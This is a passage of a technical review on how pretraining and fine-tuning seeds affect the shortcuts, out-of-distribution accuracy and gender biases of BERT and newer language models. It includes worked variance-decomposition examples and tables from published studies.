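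The constituent cases are better evidence that the clusters use different shortcuts, rather than differing only in overall quality. A model that is worse in general should be worse on every test, but the smaller cluster tends to do better on these cases. Across the hundred models, accuracy on them even falls as MNLI accuracy rises.

For QQP, the objection mostly holds. The clusters differ by 7 standard deviations on the ordinary test and by 2.4 on PAWS-QQP, and Juneja and colleagues concede that the ordinary score better predicts a model's place in the clusters. They suggest that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference in strategy. One complication is that they measured both the ordinary scores and the convexity gaps on the same validation set.

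The CoLA result suggests the opposite, but it comes from only one model. The model that separated from the others was unremarkable in distribution but the best of the 48 out of distribution. If its separation had nothing to do with generalization, the chance of it also being the best would be one in 48. Juneja and colleagues also chose the training script for CoLA because it gave more pronounced barriers than the one they used for QQP, so this result needs repeating before it can be treated as strong evidence.

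Taken together, the MNLI evidence for distinct rules is fairly good, and the evidence that basins generally correspond to rules is weak.

### Where in the network the models differ

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Brown, Godfrey and colleagues compared the internal activations of the ten best and ten worst of the hundred models on lexical overlap. One of their methods was stitching, which feeds the output of one model's lower layers directly into another model's upper layers. If the two models encode sentences the same way, the combined model should still work.

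When the join came in the first three quarters of the network, the combined models lost almost no accuracy on MNLI. Later joins caused a significant loss, but only when they combined a good model with a bad one. A second measure, which compares activation statistics, also separated good models from bad ones only in the later layers.

The models therefore seem to share most of their processing and differ in how the last few layers use it. This fits the earlier suggestion that pretraining supplied the grammatical knowledge and fine-tuning didn't determine how the models would use it. However, Brown and colleagues picked models from the extremes of the range, so the comparison doesn't show how the models in between are arranged.

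### Feature distortion and the output layer

If the differences are near the top of the network, the random output layer is an obvious possible cause. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this layer can do damage, using a linear model with two parts, a pretrained feature extractor B and an output layer v, which together compute vᵀBx.

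As in the simpler linear case, fine-tuning changes B only in the directions that the training inputs span. But here v adapts to the changed features at the same time. B still maps inputs from other directions to their old features, which no longer match the adapted v. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

A version with three numbers makes it concrete. Let the output be v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), let the correct answer be x₁ + x₂, and let pretraining supply b₁ = b₂ = 1. These features are perfect, and the model only needs v = 1. Now suppose that every training input has x₂ = 0. Fine-tuning adjusts v and b₁ together until vb₁ = 1, and b₂ never changes. With very small steps, v² − b₁² also stays constant, which determines where each run ends:

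| Starting v | Final output on (1, 0), where 1 is correct | Final output on (0, 1), where 1 is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.82 |
| −2 | 1 | −1.82 |

Every run fits the training data perfectly, but only the run that started with the right output weight is also correct outside that data. The last run gets the sign wrong there. The third row is the most realistic because BERT's output weights start close to zero. With starting weights that small, the error is similar for every seed, so this toy model predicts a shared mistake more than a spread between runs. However, a real output layer takes hundreds of features as input, and its random initial weights could favor some of them over others.

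Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. With pretrained features that are good enough, the out-of-distribution error has a lower limit that grows with

φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²|

where v₀ is the starting output layer and v* the ideal one. The limit applies at every moment of training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it.

The analysis also suggests a remedy: train the output layer first with everything else frozen, then fine-tune the whole network. The output layer then starts near a good solution, so the features should change less. Kumar and colleagues tested this on image models with ten kinds of distribution shift. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy in distribution and 59.3% out of distribution. Training only the output layer gave 82.9% and 66.2%, and the two-step method gave 85.7% and 68.9%.

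Juneja and colleagues tried the two-step method with BERT on MNLI. The convexity gaps shrank greatly and the clusters mostly disappeared, apart from a slight outlier. They expected this because training an output layer on frozen features is a convex problem, so every run should reach nearly the same output layer before full fine-tuning starts. But the scores on lexical overlap shifted only slightly, so the method did little to make the runs more accurate there.

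Differences in the initial output layer can't be the only cause of separation either. The CoLA runs all started with the same output layer and differed only in data order, but one of them ended up apart from the rest.

### Image models and newer language models

Before the BERT result, the evidence suggested that pretraining puts all fine-tuning runs in one basin. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to classify chest X-rays, drawings and other images. They generally found no barrier between two runs from the same pretrained weights. Two runs trained from scratch did have one, even when they started from the same random weights. On photographs, the from-scratch pair also ended about four times as far apart as the pretrained pair.

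*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports a similar result for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The paper adapted CLIP from one example per class and found that loss stayed low along straight lines between the weights of runs with different seeds, even though each seed also changed the training examples.

Even without a barrier, a run may not move freely through a low-loss region. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) found that the curvature of the loss can vary along a line on which the loss itself hardly changes. It argues that this variation, combined with training noise, can confine a run to one part of the region.

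It isn't clear why BERT differs from image models. Juneja and colleagues suggest that image classifiers can succeed using only local textures, whereas understanding a sentence requires a single structure that covers all of it. The difference also doesn't hold for every language model, since RoBERTa showed no clear clusters on MNLI.

Kwok and colleagues tested a newer language model, OLMo-1B, which is openly released and has about a billion parameters. They took checkpoints from after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion words or word pieces of pretraining, then fine-tuned two copies of each on school mathematics problems, with one copy slightly perturbed. Later checkpoints tended to produce higher barriers in training loss between the copies. On two of the five tasks tested with BERT, the barriers were also largest after the most pretraining. Kwok and colleagues speculate that a model can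 fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle. These results suggest that more pretraining does not always keep fine-tuning runs from separating, but a barrier in training loss does not establish that two copies follow different rules.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) measured behavior rather than loss along the line between two fine-tuned models. In one experiment, it taught each of 11 models to answer in French, German or Spanish using two methods, training on example answers and imitating the responses the model gave under a written instruction. In all 33 combinations of model and language, the model midway between the two results answered in the target language more than 87% of the time. Moving the same distance in a random direction never worked. However, both methods trained for the same specified behavior, whereas the BERT models trained on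 MNLI could learn different ones.

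## How seed effects are measured and separated

The hundred BERT models all came from one pretraining run, so they can't show how much a different run would have changed the results. To measure that, researchers have to repeat the pretraining, fine-tune each pretrained model several times, and estimate how much of the variation comes from each stage.

### Two levels of seeds

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained ten copies of BERT at each of five sizes and fine-tuned every copy five times on each of three tasks. Pretraining took about 3,840 hours on eight-core machines and fine-tuning about 1,200, or roughly 77 hours per pretraining run and 1.6 hours per fine-tuning run. This difference explains why most studies repeat only the fine-tuning.

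Statisticians call such a design crossed if every pretrained model gets the same fine-tuning seeds, and nested if each gets fresh ones. A crossed design can also show whether a particular fine-tuning seed helps every pretrained model. The calculation below treats all fine-tuning runs as fresh draws, as Zhong and colleagues do.

### Splitting the variance

Let Y be a model's score and P its pretraining seed. The law of total variance divides the variance of Y into two parts:

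Var(Y) = Var_P(E[Y | P]) + E_P(Var[Y | P])

The pretraining part, Var_P(E[Y | P]), is the variance between pretrained models after averaging each model's results over its possible fine-tuning runs. The fine-tuning part, E_P(Var[Y | P]), is the average variance among fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model.

The fine-tuning part is easy to estimate. Researchers compute the sample variance within each group of copies and average the results. The pretraining part is harder, because nobody can observe a pretrained model's expected score. They can only average a few runs, and that average still contains some fine-tuning noise. With n runs per pretrained model, the noise adds 1/n of the fine-tuning variance to the variance between the averages, so the naive estimate is too high. Zhong and colleagues prove that subtracting this amount removes the bias:

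pretraining variance ≈ (variance of the group means) − (within-group variance)/n

Suppose three pretrained models, each fine-tuned twice, get these scores:

| Pretrained model | Scores | Mean | Variance within the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10, 20 | 15 | 50 |
| B | 30, 40 | 35 | 50 |
| C | 50, 60 | 55 | 50 |

The fine-tuning variance is 50. The three means have a variance of 400, which is the naive estimate of the pretraining variance. Each mean comes from two runs, so fine-tuning noise adds 50/2 = 25 to that estimate, and subtracting it gives a corrected estimate of 375. Pretraining therefore accounts for 375/(375 + 50), or about 88% of the total variance.

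The correction barely matters here, but it can change the conclusion when the pretrained models are more alike. If the means had been 30, 35 and 40, the naive estimate would be 25 and pretraining would seem to account for a third of the variance. But fine-tuning noise alone would produce a variance of 25, so the corrected estimate is zero. (It can even come out negative, in which case the data show no sign of a pretraining effect.)

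The pretraining run can have a large effect on behavior even when it accounts for a small share of the variance. In the two-feature model, fine-tuning reversed the preferred feature in 2.3% of runs when the pretrained difference was 0.2 and in 31% when it was 0.05. Suppose half of all pretraining runs end at each value, and a model scores 1 if the reversal happened and 0 if it didn't. The pretraining run then changes the chance of a reversal more than tenfold but accounts for only about 15% of the variance in scores, because a yes-or-no outcome varies from run to run even when its probability is fixed.

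### The F statistic

The F statistic tests whether the pretraining seed has any effect at all. It divides the variance between groups by the variance within them, after scaling the variance of the means up by the number of runs behind each one:

F = n × (variance of the group means)/(within-group variance)

In the example, F = 2 × 400/50 = 16. If the pretraining seed had no effect, the top and bottom of this fraction would both estimate the fine-tuning variance, and F would usually be close to 1. With normally distributed scores and only six runs, chance alone would produce an F of 16 or more about 2.5% of the time.

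F measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. With twenty fine-tuning runs per model and the same underlying variances, F would be around 150, but the pretraining share would still be 88%.

That share is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0 to more than 99%. Even with unlimited fine-tuning runs, the lower end would rise only to about two thirds, because there are only three pretrained models. More fine-tuning runs therefore can't fully replace more pretraining runs.

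### Single examples and overall accuracy

A variance share is meaningful only if we know which quantity varies. Runs with nearly equal accuracy can still disagree on many examples, as the hundred BERT models did, because most of the disagreements cancel out in the total. Two of Zhong and colleagues' BERT-base models with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds gave different answers on 8.5% of MNLI examples, while overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

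Researchers can split the variance of overall accuracy, or split the variance on each example and average over examples. The two methods can give pretraining different shares of the variance, because overall accuracy mostly reflects changes that affect many examples together, and one stage may cause more of those changes than the other.

### True differences and test-set noise

Two models can have different test scores even if neither is more accurate in general, because a test set is a limited sample and a model can score well on it by chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, studied this by training a small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

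Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The run that scored best on one half was no better than average on the other. The top quarter of runs on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, so choosing a lucky seed would have helped very little.

Zhou and colleagues' formula, which separates answers that vary individually from answers that change together, makes it possible to remove this noise. Jordan proves that subtracting the individual part, with a small rescaling, gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in accuracy on the whole distribution behind the test:

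true variance ≈ N/(N − 1) × [Var(accuracy) − (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ)]

As before, N is the number of test examples and Cᵢ records whether a run gets example i right. Like the correction for pretraining variance, this method estimates how much variance the noise alone would produce and subtracts it. For the image classifier, the standard deviation fell from 0.149 points to 0.033.

| Models and test | Estimated true standard deviation between runs, in points |
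| --- | --- |
| Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, ordinary validation set | 0.034 |
| The same classifiers, a new test set built to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| The same classifiers, unusual viewpoints and settings (ObjectNet) | 0.179 |
| The same classifiers, sketches | 0.257 |
| BERT-base fine-tuned on a small paraphrase dataset | 0.21 |
| BERT-large fine-tuned on the same dataset | 2.08 |

The thousand ImageNet classifiers performed nearly equally well on in-distribution data but showed real differences out of distribution. Their variance in accuracy on sketches was more than 50 times that on the validation set. A run that did well on sketches was no more likely to do well on ObjectNet, so no seed was generally better out of distribution. These networks had no pretraining, so the result doesn't show how much pretraining would have helped.

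For BERT-base, the raw standard deviation on the paraphrase test was 0.80 points, and about 7% of the variance was true variation in accuracy. For BERT-large, the standard deviation was 2.24 points, and about 86% of the variance was true variation. Trying many seeds and keeping the best is therefore a reasonable strategy for BERT-large on this task but mostly a waste of effort for BERT-base.

The correction applies only to accuracy, so a small corrected variance doesn't establish that the runs follow the same rule.

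### The Multi-Bootstrap

Researchers often want to know whether one pretraining method beats another, and both the seeds and the test examples add uncertainty to the comparison. *The MultiBERTs* introduced a method called the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both. It starts with a table that has a row for each test example and a column for each pretraining seed, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some examples appear twice and others not at all.
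2. Draw columns in the same way.
3. Compute the score for each drawn seed on the drawn examples, and average over seeds.
4. Repeat, typically 1,000 times, and use the spread of the averages as the uncertainty.

If each pretrained model has several fine-tuned copies, the Multi-Bootstrap averages their results within each pretraining seed. Fine-tuning noise then becomes part of the variation between pretraining seeds, so the Multi-Bootstrap measures uncertainty about a training method's average result without separating pretraining noise from fine-tuning noise.

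Researchers can use a paired design when the change they are testing can be applied to existing pretrained models. *The MultiBERTs* tested whether extra pretraining on text with swapped gender pronouns would reduce a measure of occupational gender bias. The measure varied between about 0.1 and 0.7 across the 25 original models, which could easily have hidden an improvement. But the comparison resampled seeds in pairs, keeping each treated model with the untreated model that had the same seed, so the variation they shared largely cancelled. Average bias fell from 0.423 to 0.261, and the treated models had higher average bias in only 0.1% of resamples.

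An unpaired design is needed when the two sets of models have separate pretraining runs. The method then resamples the seeds of each set independently but uses the same test examples for both. *The MultiBERTs* compared the models that had extra pretraining with 25 new ones pretrained on the altered text from scratch. The new models appeared less biased (0.192 against 0.256), but the difference was reversed in 13.2% of resamples. Resampling only the seeds would have lowered that figure to 0.5%, and resampling only the examples to 5.3%, so ignoring either source of uncertainty would have made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

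The Multi-Bootstrap still needs a fair number of seeds. Its mathematical guarantee holds only as the numbers of seeds and examples grow large, and with five seeds it would underestimate the variance due to seeds by about a fifth.

### How many runs are needed

These methods estimate averages and variances, but the main safety concern may be a behavior that appears in only a few runs. If it appears in each independent run with probability p, the chance that it appears in none of k runs is (1 − p)ᵏ.

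| Share of runs with the behavior | Chance that five runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

Five runs that show no unwanted behavior are weak evidence of safety, because at the 95% confidence level they rule out only behaviors that appear in more than about 45% of runs.

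The runs must also be independent at every stage being studied. Fine-tuning one pretrained model 29 times can show what fine-tuning does to that model, but all 29 runs share a pretraining seed. With the variances in the worked example, they would estimate the average score of the whole procedure, including pretraining, about as precisely as 1.1 fully independent runs.

### Seed noise in a 2026 adapter study

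Few studies of current models come close to these numbers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used low-rank adapters to train several models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing datasets and training recipes, usually with one run each, before checking how much the seed mattered. For that check, they trained one version of Qwen3.6, a 36-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with three seeds.

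The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning test. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe the study had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions already written down. The study describes the variation from training as roughly twice the sampling error, which is ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions. This compares spreads in points, so the ratio of the variances would be closer to four. Reporting only the sampling error, as many papers do, would leave out the larger source of uncertainty.

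The low-scoring run's logic score was about 20 points below the others, and it failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs, so its low score wasn't just bad luck on scattered questions. In one comparison, a model recognized 84.7% of true statements as true with one seed but only 17.3% with a new seed, because it answered "unknown" instead. All three runs still reasoned in Greek, as they had been trained to do, and at similar length. The seed thus had little effect on the behavior that training specified directly, but a large effect on some other behavior.

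Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculate how many seeds a reliable comparison would need. To detect a difference Δ between two recipes with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each recipe needs about

2 × (3.24σ/Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their estimate of 4.4 points for σ, a 6.3-point difference requires 11 runs per recipe and a 3.2-point difference requires 40, more than they could afford.

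Three runs are also too few to estimate σ well. The 95% interval for σ is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting the 6.3-point difference could take anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs. The interval also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but two similar scores and one much lower one could instead mean that training occasionally fails.

They did find one accuracy effect that seemed to be more than chance when they pooled 15 separately trained models. Six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while nine that had a second training phase with ordinary conversations mixed in averaged 66.7. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance if the models were otherwise comparable (p = 0.0008). But the groups also used different versions of the training data, and a test that allowed for this was much less conclusive (p = 0.125).

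## Whether the pretraining run or the fine-tuning run decides

Three groups of researchers have repeated both stages of BERT's training to estimate how much each stage contributes to variation between models. Their findings differ but can all be true, because the groups measured different things. D'Amour and colleagues found that the pretraining seed had a clear effect on every stress test they tried, and *The MultiBERTs* attributes most of the variation in a measure of gender bias to the pretraining seed. Zhong and colleagues, however, found that the fine-tuning seed caused two to eight times as much variance as the pretraining seed.

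### Accuracy on stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of BERT-large on the same text, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each copy on MNLI 20 times. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on held-out examples from the training genres, and between 83.8% and 84.7% on genres absent from training. Their scores varied much more on most of the tests in HANS and in a suite of modified MNLI examples, some with spelling errors and some with a meaningless phrase such as "and true is true" added.

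They summarize the effect of the pretraining seed with the F statistic, which should be close to 1 if that seed has no effect. (Their table captions invert the ratio, but the text defines it correctly.) Since each pretrained model had 20 fine-tuned copies, F also gives an estimate of how much of the variance comes from pretraining:

pretraining share ≈ (F − 1)/(F + 19)

The table applies this formula to their results. The last column shows how closely the models' ranking on each test matches their ranking on ordinary MNLI examples. A value of 0 means no relation, and 1 means the same order.

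| Test | F | Estimated pretraining share | Rank correlation with MNLI accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI, training genres | 1.71 | 3% | – |
| MNLI, new genres | 20.18 | 49% | 0.11 |
| HANS | 4.95 | 16% | 0.07 |
| Length mismatch | 4.83 | 16% | 0.33 |
| Word overlap | 9.99 | 31% | 0.08 |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.02 | 36% | 0.18 |
| Antonyms | 15.46 | 42% | 0.05 |
| Negation | 19.62 | 48% | 0.17 |
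| Spelling errors | 25.11 | 55% | 0.40 |

On ordinary MNLI examples, the F statistic for the pretraining seed is low enough that it could be explained by chance. On the stress tests it is much too high for that, so the pretraining seed affects how the fine-tuned models behave on unusual inputs, as McCoy, Min and Linzen had expected.

The fine-tuning seed still accounts for more than half of the variance on most of these tests, and for about five sixths of it on HANS. These shares are rough estimates because they come from only five pretrained models. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the pretraining share on HANS runs from about 3% to 67%. D'Amour and colleagues warn that their data probably violate the assumptions of an F test.

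The pretraining seed can account for a large share of the variance and still have a small effect. It accounts for about half of the variance on new MNLI genres, but all hundred models scored within a point of one another there. On HANS, its share is smaller, but scores vary much more. *The MultiBERTs* fine-tuned 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT-base five times each and reports that accuracy on the HANS cases that contradict the heuristics varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

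Choosing the model with the best MNLI score would help little on most of these tests. The spelling-error test is a partial exception, perhaps because a misspelled sentence usually requires the same inference as the original. Scores on the stress tests are also mostly unrelated to one another. HANS accuracy had rank correlations between −0.1 and 0.2 with the other tests, so seeds that did well on HANS didn't tend to do well on the rest.

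### Reliance on gender stereotypes

Accuracy combines many kinds of error. To measure one particular shortcut, D'Amour and colleagues tested whether models associate occupations with a gender. They fine-tuned the same five pretrained models, again 20 times each, to rate how similar two sentences are. For each occupation they then computed a difference such as

similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking")

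A model with no gender association for doctors should give a difference near zero. The researchers correlated these differences with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. A high correlation means the model's associations follow the gender make-up of the workforce.

They also fine-tuned the models to work out which person a pronoun refers to. In the test sentences, the wording alone shows whether the pronoun refers to someone named by occupation or to someone else. They measured how much the model's probability of choosing the occupation changed with the pronoun's gender, and again correlated this change with the workforce figures.

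| Task | Ordinary test score | Correlation with workforce figures | F for that correlation | Estimated pretraining share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 9.66 | 30% |
| Pronouns | 0.960 to 0.965 | 0.26 to 0.51 | 7.91 | 26% |

Earlier research on pronouns had found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55 across model types, so changing only the seeds produced nearly as wide a range as changing the model type. Reliance on the shortcut correlated only weakly with the ordinary score (rank correlations of 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns). A model can therefore do well on either task without relying heavily on the stereotype.

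Both stages contributed to this variation. Among 20 fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, the main pattern of disagreement in the similarity ratings accounted for 22% of the variation. It ranged from copies that treated "woman" and "mechanic", or "man" and "nurse", as contradictory to copies that did not. The pretrained models also differed before any fine-tuning. On StereoSet, a test in which a model chooses between stereotyped, unstereotyped and nonsensical ways to complete a text, their overall scores differed by up to 3.35 points. That was more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data.

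*The MultiBERTs* studied the pronoun shortcut with many more pretraining runs. It trained five pronoun classifiers from each of its 25 pretrained models and measured their bias on Winogender, a set of template sentences covering 60 occupations. Averaged over the five classifiers from each pretrained model, bias had a standard deviation of 0.11. Averaged over random groups of five drawn from all the classifiers, as if the pretraining seed made no difference, it had a standard deviation of only 0.05.

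These two numbers also give a rough estimate of pretraining's share of the variance. A standard deviation of 0.05 for averages of five implies a total variance of about 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125 between individual classifiers. The averages for the 25 seeds have a variance of 0.11² = 0.0121, which would leave very little variance due to the classifier seed. Both figures are rounded, so the safest conclusion is that pretraining accounts for at least about two thirds of the variance.

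As a check, the researchers measured five of the pretraining seeds again with 25 classifiers each. Four looked more alike than before, so some of the original differences had been noise. The fifth still stood out, with an average bias of 0.571 against 0.368 for the seed they compared it with (p = 0.009). The p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because this was one of ten possible pairs and it involved the most distinctive seed. Even so, a gap of 0.2 is large for models that differ only in their seeds.

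The pretraining share is much higher here than the 26% that D'Amour and colleagues' pronoun results imply. One likely reason is that *The MultiBERTs* froze the pretrained model and trained only a small classifier on its output, so the second seed could change how the classifier used BERT's representations but not the representations themselves. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, which gave the second stage more influence. They also used a larger model and only five pretraining runs, so the comparison isn't exact.

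### Variation on individual examples

Zhong and colleagues asked whether larger models are better on every example or only on average. Comparing one model of each size would not have answered this, because many of the differences between them could be seed noise. On MNLI, BERT-large was right and BERT-base wrong on 7% of the examples, and the reverse was true on 4.5%. But two BERT-base models that differ only in their fine-tuning seeds disagree on about 8%.

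To separate the two, they used all 50 of their fine-tuned models at each size. They split the expected error on each example into three parts:

expected error = bias² + pretraining variance + fine-tuning variance

Here the bias is the share of runs that get the example wrong. If 80% of runs get an example right, the expected error is 0.20, the squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, and the remaining 0.16 is variance due to the seeds. If every run gets an example wrong, the error is 1 and all of it is bias.

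Averaged over the MNLI test examples, the results were as follows. The last column is the fine-tuning variance divided by the pretraining variance.

| BERT size | Layers | Bias² | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mini | 4 | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 2.1 |
| Small | 4 (wider) | 0.179 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 2.1 |
| Medium | 8 | 0.157 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 2.9 |
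| Base | 12 | 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 4.3 |
| Large | 24 | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 6.1 |

Pretraining variance fell by more than half from the smallest model to the largest, while fine-tuning variance rose by about a fifth. The two changes nearly cancelled, so the total variance stayed between 0.050 and 0.054. The larger models made fewer errors, but their individual answers depended on the seeds about as much as the smaller models' answers did, and more of that dependence came from fine-tuning.

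Some of the fall in pretraining variance might reflect higher accuracy, since a model that is always right has no variance. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared examples with the same level of bias, and repeated the analysis on question pairs and film reviews. BERT-large still had lower pretraining variance than BERT-base on all three tasks, but the order of the smaller sizes depended on the task and the error measure. Fine-tuning variance usually rose with size, apart from one reversal on the film reviews. Zhong and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each model size, so part of the trend could come from those settings.

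After allowing for seed noise, BERT-large was less accurate than BERT-mini on at least 4% of the MNLI examples. Some of those examples had wrong or doubtful labels, but many did not.

*The MultiBERTs* provides a similar comparison that includes out-of-distribution examples. It reports how often two fine-tuned models give the same answer when they share a pretraining seed and when they don't:

| Test | Disagreement, same pretraining seed | Disagreement, different pretraining seeds | Estimated pretraining share |
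| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 6.4% | 9.9% | 35% |
| HANS, cases that contradict the heuristics | 11.7% | 18.1% | 35% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two because two independent runs disagree at a rate proportional to the variance of their answers. Sharing a pretraining seed removed 3.5 of the 9.9 points of disagreement on MNLI and 6.4 of the 18.1 points on HANS, or 35% in both cases. Moving out of distribution nearly doubled the disagreement from both sources without changing each source's share. The fine-tuning seed therefore caused most of the variation in individual answers on both tests, as it did for Zhong and colleagues, though by a smaller margin than their 4.3 to 1 for BERT-base.

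### Why the balance depends on the measure

Because most disagreements cancel out in an average score, the balance there depends on which stage changes more answers in the same direction.

Suppose a test has N examples. Let σ_P² and σ_F² be the pretraining and fine-tuning variance of the result on each one, and let ρ_P and ρ_F be the average correlations between the changes that each stage causes on different examples. Then

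Var(accuracy) = σ_P²[ρ_P + (1 − ρ_P)/N] + σ_F²[ρ_F + (1 − ρ_F)/N]

As N grows, the terms divided by N shrink toward zero and only the correlated changes remain. The table shows the effect for a test of 1,000 examples with σ_P² = 0.01 and σ_F² = 0.04, where pretraining always accounts for 20% of the variance on individual examples.

| Which changes are correlated across examples | Standard deviation of accuracy | Pretraining share of the variance in accuracy |
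| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither (ρ_P = ρ_F = 0) | 0.7 points | 20% |
| Only those from pretraining (ρ_P = 0.1) | 3.2 points | 96% |
| Those from both stages (ρ_P = ρ_F = 0.1) | 7.1 points | 20% |
| Only those from fine-tuning (ρ_F = 0.1) | 6.4 points | 0.2% |

Even a modest correlation can therefore make pretraining account for almost all or almost none of the variation in the average, without changing its share of the variation on individual examples.

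On ordinary MNLI examples, changes in individual answers between seeds mostly cancel out. If all the answers changed together, Zhong and colleagues' variances for BERT-base would give accuracy a standard deviation of √0.053, or 23 points, but the actual figure was 0.2 points. Their finding that fine-tuning causes most of the variance therefore applies to individual answers rather than overall accuracy.

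The gender measures, by contrast, are designed to detect a tendency shared across occupations. If a seed strengthens the association between "woman" and one occupation but weakens it for a similar one, the correlation with workforce figures hardly changes. The correlation rises or falls when many occupations shift together toward or away from the stereotype. The StereoSet results suggest that pretrained models already differ in tendencies like this, and fine-tuning might change many individual answers while leaving these tendencies largely in place. Together with the frozen encoder, this could explain why the pretraining seed matters so much for Winogender.

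However, averaging does not always favor pretraining. The fine-tuning seed can also change many HANS answers together, as it did in the hundred BERT models, and it still accounts for most of the variance in HANS accuracy. On new MNLI genres, where total variation was small, the pretraining share was higher, at about half, perhaps because some pretrained models are slightly better overall at handling unfamiliar kinds of text.

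For BERT, both pretraining and fine-tuning affect which shortcut a model uses. Repeating only the fine-tuning would capture most of the variation on HANS, but it would miss any tendency that all the copies inherited from pretraining. In the gender tests, that tendency depended partly on the pretraining seed.

### Evidence from newer language models

BERT is pretrained mainly to fill in missing words. Most current language models are far larger and are decoders, which generate text one piece at a time. Few studies have varied both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed in such models, because training them is expensive.

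*Physics of Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of the pretraining seed alone by training decoders with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using eight seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the order of the data stayed fixed and only the initial weights changed. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, was relatively stable, so two models that predict text about equally well can have noticeably different abilities. The experiment did not include fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of this variation would remain afterward.

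Itzhak and colleagues worked with larger models but compared different pretrained models instead of different pretraining seeds. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B, a decoder, and T5-11B, an encoder-decoder, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as changing an answer when the question mentions an irrelevant number. The score for each bias compares the model's answers with and without the misleading element.

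The pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. Grouping the fine-tuned models by pretrained model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, while grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Both scores are low, so even the better grouping left a lot of overlap. Some biases also varied with the fine-tuning seed, from near zero with one seed to much stronger with another.

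This is good evidence that fine-tuning preserves some tendencies from pretraining, especially because the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of pretraining seeds, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training data, and two runs of the same recipe would probably differ less. The main experiment also used low-rank adapters, which may have limited how far fine-tuning could move each model from its starting point.

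The closest recent counterpart to the BERT experiments is *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026), which uses very small decoders trained on artificial data. Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretrained models with ten seeds each. They attributed 73.6% of the variance in out-of-distribution accuracy to the pretraining seed, compared with an estimated 16% for BERT-large on HANS.

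## What the pretrained representation fixes in advance

The pretraining seed had a large effect in Yang and Park's experiments even though their pretrained models had almost the same loss. This is possible because pretraining loss depends only on a model's predictions, while fine-tuning changes the weights that produce them. Two models can make the same predictions using different internal representations and then respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

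### Equal predictions from different representations

A small extension of the two-feature model shows how. Give each feature two weights in sequence, so that the output is v₁w₁x₁ + v₂w₂x₂, and suppose that the correct output in pretraining is x₁ + x₂. Any weights with v₁w₁ = v₂w₂ = 1 then have zero loss. Now fine-tune two such models, in very small steps, on examples in which the features are always equal and the correct output on (1, 1) has risen from 2 to 3:

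| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained w₁ and v₁ | 2 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Pretrained w₂ and v₂ | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0.5 |
| Output on (1, −1) before fine-tuning | 0 | 0 |
| Output on (1, 1) after fine-tuning | 3 | 3 |
| Output on (1, −1) after fine-tuning | 0.33 | −0.33 |

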